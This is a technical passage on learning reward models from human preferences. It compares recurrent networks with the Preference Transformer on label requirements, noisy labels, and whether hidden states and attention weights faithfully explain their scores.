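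Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also trained the three kinds of network on tasks with one pointer per item. When the pointers differed, the recurrent and feed-forward networks needed many more samples for longer sequences. When the pointers were the same, the recurrent network came much closer to the transformer.

The key task resembles the version with shared pointers, because every treasure reward depends on the same fact about the past. An LSTM only has to store one bit, so this theory gives no reason to expect it to need more labels than a transformer. In the cleaning robot task from the previous section, the reward at each step depends on whether the robot has already visited that particular tile. That is closer to the version with different pointers, so a transformer might need fewer labels.

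The theorem can't predict how many human comparisons either network would need. It assumes exact numerical outputs, whereas a comparison is a single, possibly mistaken choice between two whole segments. The pointers also give the network the relevant positions, while a reward model has to learn which earlier steps matter. The theorem doesn't give a value for $c$ either. For a sequence of 100 steps, $N^c$ is 10 if $c$ is 0.5, but 1.6 if $c$ is 0.1.

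The transformer needs almost the same number of examples at every length, but that number can still be large. With one pointer, ten numbers per item and a linear $g$, the main term of its error bound is about $\sqrt{123/n}$ for $n$ training sequences, if the network limits the size of its outputs. Reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 12,300 sequences, before including constants and logarithmic factors. This is only an upper bound, so the true number could be much lower.

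The feed-forward result is for a network with separate weights for every position, so it doesn't apply to the usual Markovian reward model, which uses the same small network at each step. It is more relevant to models that stack several steps into one input.

### Wrong labels

The number of labels a model needs also depends on how many are wrong. Early and colleagues tested this by swapping return labels between some training episodes, which adds errors without changing the overall distribution of labels. They swapped up to half of the labels in each of the four tasks set in the square and repeated each test three times.

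The models became less accurate as more labels were wrong, but the skip-connection LSTM usually remained the best. On seven of the eight measures, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as the Markovian network did with correct labels. The exception was the error in single rewards on Timer. The researchers say noise has an especially unpredictable effect there because the task has both positive and negative rewards.

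This noise test was fairly easy to pass. The Markovian network can't represent the rewards in these tasks, so it performs badly even without noise. With 30% of 5,000 labels swapped, the LSTM still had 3,500 correct ones. Some swaps also had no effect, because half of the Key episodes have a return of zero, and about a quarter of random swaps between two Key episodes would exchange one zero for another.

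Mistakes can be more damaging when there are only a few hundred comparisons. If a fraction $e$ of the answers is wrong at random, each answer carries at most

$$1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. The table shows how many answers it would take to provide as much information as 100 correct ones.

| Wrong answers | Maximum bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 188 |
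| 20% | 0.28 | 360 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 842 |

Neither Kim and colleagues nor *PrefMMT* reported a similar test on a transformer. Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves to keep mistakes rare. They expected crowdsourced answers to be noisier and left experiments with them to future work.

A large network might perform badly when some labels are wrong, because the loss gives those labels so much influence. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the choice a careful person would make on every query. The loss then has a slope of 0.05 for each correct answer and 0.95 for each wrong one. The slopes for the 10 wrong answers add up to 9.5, about twice the total of 4.5 for the 90 correct ones.

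If the model can't distinguish the queries with wrong answers from the others, its predictions settle at 0.90, where the gradients from the correct and wrong answers cancel. It becomes less confident but still ranks the clips correctly. A more flexible model can memorise the 10 wrong answers instead, which may distort its rewards for similar clips. The Preference Transformer may be more likely to memorise them than the LSTM baseline, because it has more parameters and can change its importance weights to fit a wrong answer. Dropout and shorter training would reduce the risk. Flipping the same answers in both models' training data and testing the models on correct answers would show which is less affected by the errors.

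## What hidden states and attention weights reveal

A recurrent reward model must store any past information it will need in its hidden state, and the Preference Transformer assigns each step an importance weight. Researchers can extract both from a trained network and plot them. It is much harder to establish whether such a plot explains why the model scores one segment above another.

### Hidden states of two numbers

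Early and colleagues limited each LSTM's hidden state to two numbers, so they could plot it at every step as a point on a plane. They coloured the points by the true situation in the task, such as whether the agent had the key.

On the Key task, the skip-connection LSTM's hidden states with and without the key lie in separate regions. On Timer, the states follow a curve in order of time and thin out around step 50, when the treasure's reward switches from −1 to +1. On Moving, the states also reflect whether the treasure zone is travelling left or right. On Lunar Lander, a wide gap separates the states before and after the craft completes its 50 steps on the pad. Such gaps probably help the head, which has to change the reward abruptly and can do so more easily if the states on either side are far apart. The other two LSTM models separated their states less clearly.

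The researchers also wrote some trajectories by hand and followed the hidden state through each one. On Charger, the hidden state's position on the plot indicates the charge level, with some noise that depends on where the agent started. The state's path changes when the agent enters or leaves the charging zone.

One of these hand-written trajectories exposed an error that the test set had missed. On the Key task, the agent goes to the treasure without the key and stays there until the end, which should earn nothing. The hidden state starts in the region for "treasure, no key" but gradually drifts into the one for "treasure, key". Early and colleagues suspect that their data caused this. They had filtered the episodes for treasure visits with the key but not for long stays without it, so a long stay was good evidence of having the key. The test episodes came from the same filtered data, so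 the model's average error on single rewards in this task was only 0.001.

Plots of the learned reward also showed that the model gave more reward in the upper half of Lunar Lander's hover zone, although the true reward is the same throughout. The researchers point out that this is sensible guidance for an agent, since a craft near the bottom edge can easily drop out of the zone. The model may have learned this pattern because a higher craft tends to collect more reward afterwards, and a return label doesn't specify at which step the reward arrived.

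These plots were easy to interpret because the researchers had information that nobody has about human preferences. They knew that two numbers were enough, and they used the true hidden quantity to colour the plots. For each model, they also plotted the training run with the most accurate step rewards, which they could identify only by using the true rewards. Without the colours, the Key plot would show unlabelled clusters, some of them misleading, because the states also divide by the agent's horizontal position. That position reflects the agent's two possible starting areas and is unrelated to whether it has the key.

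Plots of an LSTM's two vectors can also lead to different conclusions. In the hand-made solution to the key task, a plot of $h_t$ between the zones would suggest that the model had lost the information about the key, even though $c_t$ still holds it.

### Hidden states of hundreds of numbers

People can't visualize a 256-dimensional hidden state directly, so researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the hidden state. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) describes the method for neural networks in general. For the key task, a researcher would record hidden states from steps with and without the key, train the probe to separate them, and test it on other episodes.

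A probe's accuracy on its training examples means little, because with 200 examples and 256 numbers per state, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. The test examples should come from different episodes than the training examples, because neighbouring steps have almost the same state. An LSTM with random weights also retains traces of recent inputs, so the researcher should run the same probe on an untrained network and compare the results. A probe can only test for facts that the researcher has thought of and can label.

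Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the reward depends on the fact it recovers. Suppose the hidden state contains $k$, which is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 otherwise, and $b$, which records the side where the agent started. The head computes the reward with the formula from earlier, $\hat r=\max(0,\,z+k-1)$, where $z$ marks the treasure zone. A probe can recover both $k$ and $b$ perfectly, even though $b$ doesn't appear in the formula.

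Eggen and colleagues describe a way to check for this, called concept sensitivity. The probe's boundary between "yes" and "no" has a perpendicular direction $v$, and the sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes as the state moves in that direction:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\nabla_h\,\hat r\cdot v.$$

In this example, the starting side has no effect on the reward at the current step. The key has an effect of 1 when the agent holds it in the treasure zone, but 0 between the zones, where the reward is 0 with or without it. Averaged over a 100-step episode with 5 treasure steps, the key's effect would be only 0.05. For a recurrent model, the effect on the whole segment's score is a better measure, because a fact that doesn't matter at the current step can determine later rewards.

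A more direct check is to swap the LSTM's states between two agents. Suppose both agents are at the same spot between the zones, but only one has the key. If a researcher swaps their $h_t$ and $c_t$ and lets the LSTM continue, the rewards for the treasure should swap as well. The Preference Transformer has no such vectors, so a researcher would have to swap the agents' entire histories.

### Where the importance weights spike

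Kim and colleagues plot the rewards and importance weights for two segments from a large AntMaze dataset. In the successful segment, the weight spikes when the robot turns right towards the goal, and the reward rises as the robot gets closer. In the failed segment, the robot struggles to leave a corner and then flips over. The weight spikes at the flip, while the reward is low and falling. They also made videos with a coloured border that gets brighter as the weight increases, and report that the bright frames match what people care about.

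These are selected examples that the researchers judged by eye. Suppose each segment has three spikes, and a viewer would call 20 of its 100 steps critical. If the spikes fell at random, all three would still land on critical steps in one segment out of 125, or about 16 of the 2,000 segments in a set of 1,000 queries. The published examples may well be typical, but two plots are too few to show that.

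A spike also may not affect the score much. If every step has the same reward, even a weight of 0.9 on one step makes no difference. The table shows the three-step example from earlier, which has a score of 1.4. The last row gives the change in the score when a step is left out of the average and the other two weights are scaled up to sum to one.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
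| Importance weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight × reward | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Change in score without the step | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.90 |

Steps 1 and 2 have the same weight, but step 2 has 3.5 times the effect because its reward is further from the average. Multiplying weight by reward gives step 2 a contribution of 0, even though it has the larger effect. The products also change to 2.2, 2 and 7.2 if we add 10 to every reward, which doesn't affect any preference. The last row stays the same, so it is a better summary of what the final layer does with each step.

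### The same scores with flat weights

As shown earlier, equal weights with rewards of (0.6, 0, 3.6) also give the example a score of 1.4. The general method is to replace each reward $\hat r_t$ with $H w_t\hat r_t$ and set every weight to $1/H$. If the weight at a step depends only on that step and earlier ones, the new reward does too, and the replacement leaves every segment's score unchanged.

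The Preference Transformer's weights also depend on later steps, so this recipe can fail. In the earlier variation on the example, changing only step 3 altered the weights from (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The recipe would give step 1 a reward of 0.6 in the original segment and 1.2 in the changed one, but a causal model can't give the same first step two different rewards.

The earlier construction, which turns any scoring rule into history-dependent rewards, still works. With equal weights of 1/3, each reward must be three times the change in the score when its step is added. With the original attention, step 1 alone scores 1, and steps 1 and 2 together score 0.375. Each of these steps changes the score by the same amount in both segments, so the new rewards depend only on the past.

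| Model and segment | Rewards | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original segment | 1, 0, 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Original model, changed segment | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Equal-weight model, original segment | 3, −1.875, 3.075 | 1/3 each | 1.4 |
| Equal-weight model, changed segment | 3, −1.875, 0.075 | 1/3 each | 0.4 |

The two models make the same prediction for every query with segments of this length, so no number of preference labels on such queries could distinguish them. Yet only one has a clear spike in its importance weights. The location of a spike therefore depends partly on how the network happened to divide each step's contribution between its weight and its reward. The architecture and training procedure may favour one division, perhaps a sensible one, but that has to be tested.

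### A weight on a step is not a weight on an event

The causal layer mixes information from earlier steps into each vector before the preference attention layer computes the weights. In segment A of the key task, the agent is in the key zone at steps 1 and 2 and in the treasure zone at steps 6 to 8. Suppose a Preference Transformer divides nearly all the weight equally among the three treasure steps and gives each a reward of 3. The score is then about 3, and the key visit has almost no weight. But if the agent had not picked up the key before reaching the treasure, all three rewards would be 0, and so would the score. A viewer who read the weights as a list of important events would miss the key visit.

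The causal layer's attention could reveal the link between the key and the treasure, since the treasure steps have to attend to the key visit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing a model's output among its inputs, describes two ways to trace information back through the layers. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the connection that carries a step's own vector past the attention, and then multiplies the resulting matrices together. If each treasure step gives 90% of its causal attention to the key visit, rollout passes 45% of the importance weight back to that visit. However, rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward network, so it still doesn't measure the effect on the score. Relevance propagation instead distributes the score itself backwards through the attention and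 the feed-forward network, keeping the total the same at each layer.

Some reward learning already uses attention to measure importance. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) trains a separate transformer to predict the next state, averages its attention over the layers, and uses the result as the importance of each state and action when updating the reward model. These weights don't come from preference labels, so reward training can't adjust them to offset changes in the rewards. But they reflect which steps help predict what happens next, and a viewer may care about something else. For example, a robot's speed helps predict its next position at every step, even when the viewer's choice depends only on whether the robot spilled a drink.

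### The debate about attention as explanation

Language researchers have argued about this since 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained LSTMs that read a text in both directions and put an attention layer on top. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive. Such a model weights the LSTM's output $h_t$ at each word by $\alpha_t$, adds up the results and applies a linear map $\theta$. For a yes-or-no task, that is the same as

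$$\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t),$$

a weighted sum of one number per word. The Preference Transformer's segment score has the same form, with $w_t$ in place of $\alpha_t$ and $\hat r_t$ in place of $\theta\cdot h_t$. The results are therefore more relevant to preference attention than most work on language models, although an LSTM that reads in both directions mixes in later words as well as earlier ones.

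Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with more attention should matter more to it. They measured each word's importance by the gradient of the output with respect to that word and, separately, by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared each of these rankings with the ranking by attention using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The ranges below cover the two classes in each task.

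| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leaving words out | Each word encoded separately, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup topic | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much better when the network encodes each word separately, and the researchers attribute the difference to the LSTM's mixing of words. By this reasoning, step weights should be easier to interpret in a reward model with Markovian rewards than in the Preference Transformer.

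They also changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the model had attended most to the word "waste", but the researchers found weights concentrated on "was" that produced the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights also often made little difference. The main exception was positive diabetes cases, where a few words in the notes are decisive and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

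*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by setting attention weights to zero. Removing the item with the most attention often had a larger effect than removing another one, but in many cases neither had much effect. Reversing a decision often required removing many items, especially when earlier layers had mixed in context.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights in these experiments too freely. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes its attention from the input, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

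They proposed four tests, which they ran on the same kind of LSTM:

- **Equal weights.** They retrained the model with the attention fixed to be uniform. On two news tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01, so the learned weights couldn't explain much there. On diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random seeds.** They trained eight models per task to find out how much attention varies by chance. It was stable for short film reviews, but not for negative diabetes cases.
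- **Reusing the weights.** They gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending as differently as possible.

The adversary could match the predictions with clearly different attention weights, but they were not as different as those Jain and Wallace had found. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

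| Task | Equal weights | Its own learned weights | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the LSTM's weights were far more useful to another model than the adversary's, so they must contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternative weights should still worry anyone who wants a single true account of the model's reasoning. They distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model actually does. Kim and colleagues' AntMaze plots are evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

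For the Preference Transformer, the equal-weight model constructed above is the kind of alternative these researchers were looking for. It is a complete model that gives the same scores as the original on every segment, so the objection about choosing weights separately for each text doesn't apply. But it isn't clear that training would ever produce it, and its existence doesn't make the trained weights useless.

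Later work has mostly settled on a middle position. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that neither side had definitive theoretical support. Eggen and colleagues accept that attention doesn't directly determine the output, but found that it can still improve explanations when combined with other methods. One of their methods multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the preference attention layer, the gradient for $A_{it}$ is $\hat r_t/H$, so summing the products over $i$ gives exactly $w_t\hat r_t$, with the arbitrary constant described above. Their version also sets negative gradients to zero, which would erase a fall with a reward of −3, even though that fall may have decided the preference.

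Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the debate and conclude that attention plots are useful for forming hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires changing the model and measuring the result. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), for example, a language model was told not to use a certain word but sometimes used it anyway. Its average attention to that word in the instruction was almost the same when it complied (0.012) as when it didn't (0.011), and its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The study describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where information could come from but not how the model uses it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, also treats raw attention as only a partial view of how information flows through a network.

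### Tests for either network

Early and colleagues come closest to running a test of this kind on a recurrent reward model. They changed the input using hand-written trajectories and checked whether the state and reward changed accordingly. Kim and colleagues don't report removing steps, comparing the importance weights of different training runs, or asking people which moments they based their answers on.

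Removing steps, which seems the simplest way to test whether attention weights are faithful, can give misleading results. If the weight on a fall is faithful, removing the fall should change the score more than removing an ordinary moment. But removing step 40 from a 100-step segment also makes the robot jump from one position to another and gives all the later steps the wrong position codes. The score might change for those reasons alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem by defining a faithful explanation as one that predicts the effects of changes to the input, where the changes are of a kind the model encountered in training.

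With a simulator, a researcher can meet this condition by returning to the state just before the fall, choosing different actions and letting the robot continue to step 100. Doing the same at randomly chosen steps provides a baseline. Events can also substitute for each other. If the agent visits the key zone twice before it reaches the treasure, preventing only one visit changes nothing, but preventing both reduces the score to zero. The test should therefore include pairs of events as well as single ones. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem with removing parts of a network.

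A researcher could find out which part of the past a reward depends on by restarting the model at different steps. Resetting an LSTM's state at step $t$ is the same as giving it a segment that begins at $t$. For a transformer, the researcher would drop the earlier steps and number the rest from 1. In segment A, the treasure reward should still be 1 if the model starts at step 2, which is in the key zone, and 0 if it starts at step 3. The restarted input resembles the training data, because both networks were trained on segments that begin in the middle of a recording. This test gives results in the same units for both networks, unlike a plot of hidden states or attention.

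Kim and colleagues could measure agreement between their eight training runs by comparing the importance weights on the same segments, without collecting new labels. If the models predict the same preferences but their weights spike in different places, the spikes aren't a reliable guide to what the labels contain. Agreement would be more convincing if it exceeded what position alone explains, since all eight models might give more weight to the end of every segment.

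Hidden states need a different comparison, because their coordinates have no fixed meaning. For example, reversing the sign of one number in an LSTM's state, along with the weights that produce and use it, leaves the network's rewards unchanged. Researchers could instead compare how well the same fact can be decoded from each model and how much the rewards change when they swap the states. Models that agree perfectly could still be wrong, because they all learn from the same data and could share an error like the drift towards "key".

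People could also mark the moment that decided each answer. If they mark a 10-step window in a 100-step clip, equal weights would put 10% of the attention there, so a model that puts 35% there on new clips is giving extra weight to moments that people also consider important. For an LSTM, the equivalent measure is how much the score changes when a simulator replaces the marked moment. This comparison tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because people may be wrong about what swayed them, and a model can predict their answers from something else that tends to happen at the same time.

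A scripted teacher with known weights avoids the first of those problems. The myopic teacher of Lee and colleagues puts 65% of its total weight on the last ten of 100 steps. Training a Preference Transformer on its answers would show whether the importance weights put a similar share on those steps. They might not, even if the model predicts every answer correctly, because this teacher's weights depend only on the step number, which the position codes supply. The network could therefore keep its importance weights equal across steps and make its rewards grow towards the end of the segment.
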